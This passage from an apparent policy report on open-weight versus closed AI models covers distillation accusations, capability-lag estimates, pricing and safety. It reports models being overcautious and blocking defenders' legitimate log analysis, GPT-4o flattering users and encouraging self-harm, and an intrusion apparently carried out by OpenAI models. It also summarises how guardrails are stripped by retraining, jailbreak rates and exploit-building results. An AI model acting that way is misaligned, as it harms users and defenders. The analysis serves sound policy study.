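The public denials have come from people outside the accused companies. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*, and in September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. Alibaba didn't respond when Reuters and the state-run Global Times asked about Anthropic's letter. The Global Times interviewed Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime,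 for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). He said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian may be right about Anthropic's motives, but his comments don't address whether Alibaba's staff used 25,000 fake accounts.

Outsiders cannot check the accusations because Anthropic has not published its records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since the accused companies are its competitors and it uses the findings to argue for tighter chip export controls. The three agencies' support is some evidence that the accusations are true, though the agencies may have relied partly on the laboratories' own data.

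However, Anthropic's claims are detailed enough that it would be embarrassing if they were wrong. It says that account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that other companies saw some of the same people using their services. It also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These companies probably did query Claude on a large scale.

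How much the companies gained is far less certain. Anthropic wrote in February that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the distilled data. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of tokens a large model is trained on, although a small set of very good examples can improve a model a lot late in training.

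K3 is also hard to explain by distillation alone. One of its new design features let a test model match a standard one using 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) puts the total improvement over the previous generation at about two and a half times. Moonshot could not have learned a design like that from Claude's answers. It may well have both distilled Claude and done good engineering, in which case blocking distillation would slow it down but not stop it.

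### Measuring the capability lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI has published several estimates since October 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published two, both for hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
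|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking, two open models of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, best open model | 6 to 7 months |

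Epoch AI's general estimates use its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time between that earlier date and the day itself, and the four months in the table is the average of these lags.

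The measured lag depends heavily on the meaning of "significantly". Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. Going by these scores alone, K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag was more than five months. But both scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

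The apparent rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind. Epoch AI calculated the October 2025 figure differently, by averaging over levels of ability instead of over days, and gave a central estimate of 3.5 months with a range of 1.1 to 5.3. Four months is well inside that range. The older figure also covers almost three years in which the gap varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model.

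AISI compared open and closed models on hacking alone. Its staff gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, putting it four months behind. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about five months behind.

AISI also tested how well the models could attack simulated company networks. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. In this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders and alarms of a real one. Each full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5.

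The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reached a compatible conclusion about GLM-5.2, judging that it was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October Z.AI had a successor, GLM-5.3, which led the open models on a hacking version of Epoch AI's index. It matched the level the closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

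### Why the estimates differ, and why the true lag is longer

Some of the disagreement is real, because open models are closer to the frontier at some tasks than at others. Hacking seems to be one of their weaker areas. Another is furniture assembly, where Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at following photographs of half-built IKEA products. A single figure for the lag hides these differences, and a company that sells coding help needs a different figure from a government worried about cyberattacks.

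The lag also depends on when it is measured. It drops when a strong open model comes out, then grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks when it was released in June. If no open developer had improved on it by September, the lag would have been seven months. AISI compares release dates, so it measures the lag at its lowest, whereas Epoch AI's daily average includes the long stretches between releases. This may explain part of the difference between AISI's four months in the summer and Epoch AI's six to seven in the autumn.

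Public benchmarks probably overstate the ability of open models. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public tests. A few errors have the opposite effect. For example, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

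The largest omission from these estimates is models that the public cannot use. The estimates all count from a closed model's release, but its developer had it earlier. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. An open developer that matched o3 that August would have been four months behind the public release and about eight months behind OpenAI itself. The estimates exclude unreleased models like Anthropic's Model 2 entirely.

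Only the lag behind released models matters for a laboratory's sales, because customers can't choose unreleased ones. The lag behind unreleased models matters more for AI research and national power. Neither lag measures the distance between China and the United States, because Chinese companies keep some of their own models closed.

All of the estimates also measure past progress. A lag of four months means that today's best open model matches the best closed model of four months ago. Open models could take more or less than four months to match today's best closed model, or might never match it. AISI warns that it cannot predict from its result whether open models will repeat the most recent advances in hacking.

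### What would break the trend

An open model that led outright would be the clearest break from the pattern of open models trailing closed ones. To count, it should score above every released closed model on several indexes, including some with private questions, and stay there for more than a few weeks. The last condition is needed because Llama 3.1 tied with the best closed model in 2024, but the tie lasted only about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini, and the closed laboratories were soon ahead again. K3 came first in one ranking, for building web pages, but was never first overall.

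An open model could also top the rankings because closed laboratories had stopped releasing their best work. Customers might switch to it, and this would put downward pressure on prices, but the laboratories' relative abilities would not have changed.

The other kind of break is easier to miss because it can happen while the lag stays the same. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar without guardrails. This works only if the repairs take less time than the lag, so a six-month lag is too short for a flaw that takes a year to fix. In biology, Amodei expects that defending against a new virus would take years even in the best case, so a lag of months would not be enough.

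When open models trail the frontier by a steady lag, any sudden advance there also reaches them after the same delay. In April 2026 AISI measured some of its largest jumps ever in hacking ability, in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models followed four to seven months later, the same ability would be available to everyone between August and November. Epoch AI's October estimate implies that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of March or April, so it was close to that jump, though it may not have made it yet.

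GLM-5.3 was already good enough to help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from that code. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, and that a victim would only have had to click once.

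## What the spread of capable models does to competition

A closed laboratory makes most of its money in the months before anyone else can offer an equally good model. If a free or stolen model shortens that period, customers will pay less, each training run will earn less, and investors should be less willing to fund the next one. Prices fell steeply in 2026. There is much less evidence that returns on training have also fallen, and the laboratories' spending has kept growing.

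### Prices and market share

Companies that run a published model compete with one another on price and have no training costs to recover, so a closed model of similar quality looks expensive by comparison. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, compares two models that had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index in January 2026. A million tokens cost $1.20 with the open Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

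Customers have since moved a great deal of work to open models. The best public figures come from Vercel and OpenRouter, which pass developers' requests on to many models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives shares up to July, and *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) adds Vercel's figures for August. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers a larger marketplace through November.

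| 2026 | Marketplace | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Vercel | 11% | under 4% |
| June | Vercel | 29% | under 4% |
| July | Vercel | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | Vercel | 56% | 14% |
| Late November | OpenRouter | 78% | just over 25% |

Open models now process most of the tokens on these marketplaces but receive a small share of the spending. Vercel's token and spending shares for August imply that customers paid about eight times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

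Neither marketplace is a fair sample of all customers. OpenRouter's figures leave out consumer apps and everything that laboratories sell directly or through cloud companies, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Marketplace users are also likely to shop around more than other customers, so these figures probably overstate how far the whole market has moved.

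Some large companies have switched too. US senator Cotton (2026), who was worried about dependence on China, wrote to the commerce secretary in July that Airbnb runs a chatbot on Alibaba's Qwen and that the coding company Cursor built an agent on Kimi. He added that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for one of its Copilot products. But only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

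Switching does not always hurt the leader. Google's share of Vercel's tokens fell from 24% to 10.7% in July, and most of what it lost went to DeepSeek. Anthropic received 65% of all spending that month for 30% of the tokens, and its average price rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times everyone else's, partly because Claude Fable 5 went back on sale. Vercel concluded that DeepSeek and Anthropic's Opus models had never really competed, because customers first decide how good a model they need and then compare prices.

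Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 are more of a threat to Anthropic because they can do some of the harder work. In July they became the first open models to win significant business on Vercel at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. OpenRouter's customers spend the most on writing software, and by late November K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was second in that category with 10.1% of spending, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 22% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*).

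### Why prices fell

The average price of a token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November. Much of the fall came from customers buying differently, so it overstates how much less laboratories can charge. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) attributes 28% of the fall to the move to open models and 33% to caching, in which a server reuses text it has already processed. New models launching at lower prices contributed only about 3%. Vercel's data for July are similar, in that the average price would have stayed roughly level if customers had kept June's mix of models.

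The laboratories then cut their own prices. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes by date. On 30 July, two weeks after K3's launch, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. OpenAI's own chart showed that Luna would otherwise have been worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. By late September, a newer Luna cost $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $1 for the June version and $0.14 for DeepSeek's V4 Flash at its April launch.

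By the autumn, price competition had spread to top-end models. In its July figures, Vercel had found it only "in the part of the market with the least money in it". In September, Anthropic kept the main prices of Fable 5.1 the same as Fable 5's but charged 75% less for cached input. Woolf estimates that this made the model 70 to 75% cheaper for coding agents, which resend the same long conversation at every step.

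It is hard to say how much open models contributed to these price cuts. Woolf thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are responding to each other's cuts, but doubts that any company would lower a price by 80% without outside pressure. In mid-July, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) named both Claude and cheap Chinese models as the competition that OpenAI's chief executive wanted to counter. OpenAI and Anthropic attribute the cuts to efficiency. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 takes less computing power to run than Opus 5. If its costs fell as much as its prices, its profit on each sale did not shrink.

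A laboratory's ability to fund its next training run depends more on its profit than on its prices, and outsiders can't see the profit on each model. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, says in *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) that the price war is reducing the laboratories' ability to profit from AI. He may well be right, though the laboratories can make up some of the loss by selling more. Spending through Vercel grew by 37% in July even as the average price fell.

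### What a lead is worth

An invented example shows how the return on a training run depends on the length of a laboratory's lead. The laboratory spends $4 billion on training a model and sells it for 12 months. Until a free model matches it, the laboratory makes $1 billion a month after paying to run the model. After that it has to cut its prices, and makes only $0.1 billion a month. With a lead of *L* months, it makes, in billions of dollars,

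*L* × 1 + (12 − *L*) × 0.1

With a six-month lead, the laboratory brings in $6.6 billion, a 65% return on its $4 billion investment. With a two-month lead, it brings in $3 billion and loses a quarter of the investment. With no lead, perhaps because a thief posted the weights online on launch day, it brings in $1.2 billion and loses 70%. It needs a lead of just over three months to break even.

Investors who expected a two-month lead would put in no more than $3 billion, and only about $1.8 billion if they wanted the original 65% return. But a smaller training run would probably produce a weaker model, which a free model could match even sooner.

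The example also depends on how much customers will pay the laboratory once a free model is just as good. Suppose enough of them stay that the laboratory then makes $0.5 billion a month instead of $0.1 billion.

| Lead | Return if it makes $0.1 billion a month after the match | Return if it makes $0.5 billion a month after the match |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | +65% | +125% |
| 2 months | −25% | +75% |
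| None | −70% | +50% |

If its customers are loyal, the laboratory makes money even without a lead. Real customers could be loyal because of long contracts, security approvals or habit. But on Vercel's service, changing models takes one line of code, and Vercel attributes Anthropic's high prices to what cheaper models still can't do. If that holds elsewhere, the middle column is closer to the truth, and Anthropic's premium could shrink quickly once an open model really matched Anthropic's best model.

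A single theft may also cost a laboratory less than a shorter lead on every model. If a thief leaks one model at launch, the laboratory in the middle column loses $5.4 billion, but its next model can still have a six-month lead. If open developers get faster and cut every lead from six months to two, the laboratory loses $3.6 billion on each model, and by the second model its total loss exceeds that from the theft.

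### Investors' reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model as a free download on 20 January 2025. It had reported spending only about $5.6 million on chip time for the final training run of R1's underlying model, not counting earlier research. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, fell by 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion of its value, at the time the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The Nasdaq index fell by about 3%.

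Investors could not sell shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not publicly traded, so they sold shares in a chip supplier. The fall in its share price therefore reflects how much they expected laboratories to spend on chips rather than how much they thought a model was worth. They may have thought that training had become cheap, or that free models had made it unprofitable. Either would mean fewer chip sales. The week's delay is also odd, since anyone could already download R1.

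The fears about spending were wrong, at least for the next two years. Nvidia's shares regained about half their loss the next day, and by July 2025 the company was worth $4 trillion, more than before R1. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google would invest at least $350 billion in AI in 2025 and more than $400 billion in 2026. Cheaper models also led customers to use far more of them. On OpenRouter, paid tokens grew 52-fold between early January and late November 2026, so total spending rose 8.4-fold even though the average price fell.

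A similar shock could do more damage to a laboratory that has public shares, because a fall in its share price would make new money more expensive to raise. After K3's launch, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations depended on frontier AI remaining scarce. Anthropic still filed to go public in October. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that long-term interest rates on US bonds moved in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models. It suggests that investors may expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently, but the finding is little evidence of how much money any one laboratory can raise.

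### What a leak does not transfer

A company that obtains a rival's weights gets one finished model, but not the chips to serve it, the rival's customers or the engineers who know why it works. Luong notes that laboratories also treat their mix of training data and the design of their computing systems as trade secrets, and that outsiders can't collect some of the data, such as a company's own search results. The rival still has all of this and has probably started training its next model.

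Running a model takes chips, so a rival with many chips gains more from leaked weights than a rival with few. In another invented example, a copied model earns $2 per million tokens after running costs. A company with enough spare chips to produce 10 trillion tokens a day would make $20 million a day. A company with a hundredth of those chips would make $200,000 a day from the same weights. The larger company could also use the copy to write training data and run experiments for its next model, which takes more chips.

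A company with plenty of chips and a weak model would therefore gain the most from a stolen model, while one whose own model is already as good would gain very little. The shortage of chips in China limits what its developers could earn from a stolen American model. Bloomberg Intelligence put the 2025 investment of China's main cloud providers at less than $40 billion, while Bank of America's estimate for the whole country was $98 billion. Big American companies have the chips but would very likely end up in court if they sold a stolen model openly.

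They have no such problem with a legally published model. OpenRouter counted 131 companies running models for its customers in 2026, up from 78 the year before. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) points out that open models increase demand for Microsoft's cloud services and Nvidia's chips. Both companies signed a letter in July asking the US government not to restrict open models.

### Who gains from cheaper models

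Customers gain much of what a laboratory loses to a free model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that for many routine tasks cheaper models are good enough and can cost up to 50 times less. Some of those tasks would not have been worth doing at the old price.

Besides saving customers money, an open model gives them more control, as Chan (2026) explains in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*. They can keep running it if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or loses permission to sell. The companies that signed the July letter argued that restrictions would leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" and create single points of failure. Many of them would profit from open models, but they are right that one supplier's breakdown does less harm when customers can switch to another.

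Open models have made the market less concentrated in some ways. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their share to independent developers and Chinese companies. But it also found signs that DeepSeek and Qwen might come to dominate. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's models handled 46% of the tokens that went to open models over the year to November. Users can keep the DeepSeek model they have and choose who runs it, but they depend on DeepSeek for better versions.

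Nobody has measured these benefits well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of what open models contribute to the economy, and falling token prices reflect only part of that contribution. A full estimate would also have to account for any research that laboratories give up because it is no longer profitable.

### Does copying speed up the race or slow it down?

People who worry about AI safety often want the leading laboratory to have a comfortable lead, so that it can stop to fix a problem without falling behind. Suppose the invented laboratory holds back its finished model for two months of safety work while the free rival arrives on schedule. In the middle column, the delay costs it $1.8 billion whether it started with a six-month lead or a two-month one. But it still earns a 20% return if it started with six months, whereas it loses 70% of its money if it started with two.

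The opposite view is that copying makes racing pointless. If everyone has an equally good model within weeks, being first earns very little, and no sensible investor would pay billions for it. A laboratory that is behind also has less reason to hurry, because it can wait and copy. On this view, strong protection for models intensifies the race by increasing the reward for being first.

The two sides mostly disagree about whether a laboratory whose lead is shrinking will spend less on its next model or hurry to finish it and get ahead again. Economists call the second response escaping competition, and it makes sense as long as customers will still pay extra for the best model. They did in 2026, as Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel shows.

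The best evidence against the idea that copying slows the race is that investment kept rising after the releases of R1 and K3. If the idea were right, investment should have fallen as open models narrowed the gap with the leaders. This evidence isn't conclusive, because no open model has yet eliminated the premium the leaders can charge. If one did, and investors still funded ever larger training runs, the evidence against the idea would be much stronger.

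Some evidence suggests that competition makes it hard to slow down alone. In mid-September 2026, Amodei and Altman both called for a coordinated slowdown at the frontier. On 22 September, their companies released cheaper models within hours of each other. These models were not a major step up in ability, as Nolan notes, so the releases did not break any promise. Still, the calls for coordination are what one would expect if neither company thought it could risk stopping alone.

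Open models may have little to do with that, however. OpenAI and Anthropic were watching each other at least as closely as they were watching Moonshot, and would probably have raced without any Chinese competition. The pressure has not put an end to caution, either. Anthropic still delayed a training run to improve its security, and it says that Opus 5.5 went through its most rigorous alignment testing to date. Records of how long each laboratory tested its models before release would be better evidence, because they would show whether testing time shrank whenever a strong open model came out.

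The argument that copying slows frontier development is weakest for models that a laboratory never intends to sell. A laboratory that uses its best model to speed up its own research doesn't need customers to pay a premium for it. Even a two-month lead might be worth billions to such a laboratory if it could use the time to get further ahead.

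## What the spread of capable models does to safety

Nobody can take away an open-weight model or monitor how people use it, which is part of why it is useful. A hospital, for example, can run one without sending patients' records to anyone. But this also means that nobody can cut off a criminal who misuses the model. The danger a release adds depends on what criminals could already do without the model and how well everyone else has prepared.

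### What a developer loses after release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. When the paper was written, people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had found a similar fault in it, the company could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

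The developer also can no longer monitor its model's users. On its own servers, it could ban an account that kept asking for help breaking into the same company's network, and look for others that behaved the same way. Once the weights are public, it usually can't tell whether an attacker used its model, even after the attack. Tse and colleagues add that it can't make the copies label their output, so fake pictures and phishing emails become harder to recognise.

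The guardrails on a downloaded model are also easy to remove. Filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, which a user can leave out. Refusals are part of the model itself, but further training can remove them. A model gets most of its knowledge from the long first stage of training and learns to refuse later, from far fewer examples, so somebody can undo the refusals without losing much of the knowledge. Further training can even weaken guardrails by accident, as in research cited by Tse and colleagues where the training data was ordinary and harmless.

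According to Casper and colleagues, users have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their guardrails, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Few criminals have the skill and hardware to retrain a model the size of Kimi K3. But as Tse and colleagues point out, one capable team can remove its guardrails and publish the result for everyone else to use.

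### How models respond to dangerous requests

The nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 against closed models on tasks in hacking and in biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

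CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But in 10 other tasks, CAISI asked the model to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, without mentioning any malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused, though each task allowed it up to 300 turns. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison.

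SaferAI's and CAISI's results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks resembled the second set. A security researcher and a criminal might ask for a working attack on Chrome in the same words, so a model that only looks for stated bad intentions will help both. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai uses on its hosted service, and an attacker would probably do the same.

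Z.ai did more for its next model, GLM-5.3. Reporters Baptista and Chen describe systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the tests, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution, but the result for GLM-5.3 is in line with what SaferAI and CAISI found for its predecessor.

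Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that researchers at the nonprofit Far.ai got past the guardrails of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request. But both companies can block a jailbreak for every user once they know about it.

### Marginal risk

A model that helps criminals does not necessarily make the world more dangerous, because they may already have something just as good. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do:

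marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

GLM-5.2's hacking ability shows how much the answer depends on the second term. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, CAISI measured a success rate of 39% for GLM-5.2 and estimated 32% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an earlier open model. GPT-5.5 scored about 70% with its outer safeguards off. Attackers with access to neither V4 Pro nor a jailbroken GPT-5.5 gained the most from GLM-5.2's release. Those already using V4 Pro gained about seven percentage points, and those who knew a reliable jailbreak for GPT-5.5 gained nothing, except perhaps privacy and a lower price.

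Other tests suggest that GLM-5.2 was still a limited tool for cyberattacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it solved none of the long challenges that require an attacker to complete many steps. It often got through reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to build on it. GLM-5.2's release therefore probably added modest risk, mostly by helping people who could already do the rest of an attack themselves.

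These scores leave out cost, and a cheaper model can add risk even if it is no more capable. AISI compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker using V4 Pro could go after about 45 targets for what one would cost with Opus 4.5.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI made a similar comparison for biology to find out what someone could get out of the model by tampering with it. The tests covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn in a laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. The best models of the time were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

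The release of gpt-oss-120b looks worrying because it made almost the same knowledge as the closed model's available where no one can monitor its use. It looks much less worrying compared with other open models, since DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well and anyone could already download them. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, but it published the model anyway, so it presumably thought the addition was small. A good score on questions about laboratory work also falls short of an ability to do the work.

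A model adds more risk when it is the first of its level that anyone can download. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of attack each year, and 12 succeed with the tools they have, including closed models with guardrails. If they also had an open model that would help anyone, 40 would succeed, so the first such model adds 28 successful attacks a year. A second, equally capable model adds almost none, because the attackers already have the first.

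If a rival was going to publish an equally good model three months later in any case, the first developer is responsible only for the attacks in those three months:

28 × 3/12 = 7

This reasoning can go badly wrong when both developers use it. Each can say that the other was about to publish and conclude that its own release added few attacks, but the 28 attacks still happen every year. Zhang notes that estimates of marginal risk need a shared baseline, and that developers often find it hard to agree on one. The baseline also moves with each release. Nine models that each add three attacks do nearly as much harm as one that adds 28, but none of the nine would look alarming by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases add up.

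Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, propose basing the amount of testing on how capable a model is compared with the best closed models, with the lightest checks for models well below them. This could miss an important case, because a model months behind the best closed models can still be the first model of its capability without enforceable guardrails. Their framework partly makes up for this by using a lower threshold for what counts as a dangerous ability in an open model.

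GLM-5.3 may be such a case. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, close to Mythos Preview's 56. Yet by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, the Interconnects writer, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a known attack is evidence against the idea that disaster follows within weeks. But a month is a short time for planning a large attack, and victims often can't find out which model an attacker used.

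### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", the industry's letter against restrictions on open models. Meta and Perplexity had signed it too, and OpenAI was on a longer list of signatories that Microsoft published. The letter warned against dependence on a few providers and argued that wide access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but thought it at least as likely that wide access helps attackers more.

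Everyone in this argument has a commercial interest in it. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that open models lower costs for companies like Replit, which signed the letter and builds its products on other companies' models. OpenAI may worry about the government deciding which models companies can offer. Anthropic, which did not sign, makes its money from closed models.

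The best evidence for the letter's side comes from an intrusion at Hugging Face that OpenAI later admitted its own models had carried out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading closed models, but the guardrails blocked the log because it was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also meant that the log's references to passwords and keys did not have to leave the company.

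A practitioner at the security firm Suzu Labs had the same trouble. He told the trade publication SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because the guardrails of newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. The caution that made Opus 4.7 look so good in SaferAI's test therefore also hinders defenders.

Closed laboratories try to reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders freer access, through programmes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. These programmes could have helped Hugging Face if it had enrolled before the break-in, though it would still have had to send the log to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it. It also says its experience is not an argument against guardrails on hosted models.

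The model that helped Hugging Face could interpret an attacker's log, but in Irregular's tests it could not complete a long attack of its own. Defenders may therefore get much of the benefit of open models from ones some way behind the frontier. To search software for unknown flaws, however, defenders need the same skill as attackers and will want the best model available.

The usual argument that hacking in general favours attackers is that they need only one way in, whereas defenders have to guard all of them. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, is more optimistic, and told reporters that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics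 in a week but a hospital can't. Both are partly right, because a fix for a flaw in common software protects millions of machines, but only after their owners have installed it.

Defence is harder in biology than in software, because a software fix costs almost nothing to copy, while a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and then given to people one at a time. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using widely available materials. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, to show how long even a very fast defence takes. He offers no evidence that current models can do what he fears, and says that tests should settle the question. But the letter's argument relies on defenders being able to act on what they learn, and in biology they mostly can't act as fast as a software company can.

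### What defenders can do with a few months

Defenders first made serious use of the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking capability in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after the organisations got access.

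Finding 10,000 flaws is impressive, but someone still has to write a repair, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it on the machines that need it. A browser company with automatic updates can do all three steps in days or weeks. In four to seven months, a well-run business could also scan its own code, improve its alarms and backups, and set up a local model as Hugging Face recommends. None of this requires new inventions, but it does require staff who may already have too much to do.

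Other jobs will take longer than that. Factories and hospitals run equipment that they can't easily switch off, and some of the manufacturers have gone out of business or stopped issuing updates. Old copies of a faulty component can remain in thousands of products without the owners knowing. A government could require companies that make custom DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, one of the measures that Tse and colleagues list, but passing such a law and persuading other countries to follow would probably take years.

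The head start also goes only to the people who get access. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software outside these programmes may have to wait for an open model, and will get it on the same day as attackers. Z.ai used this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that strong defensive tools should not belong to a few closed-model companies. It is fair to complain that few defenders had Mythos Preview, but letting more of them into the programmes would also help, without giving attackers the same tools.

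### Safeguards for open models

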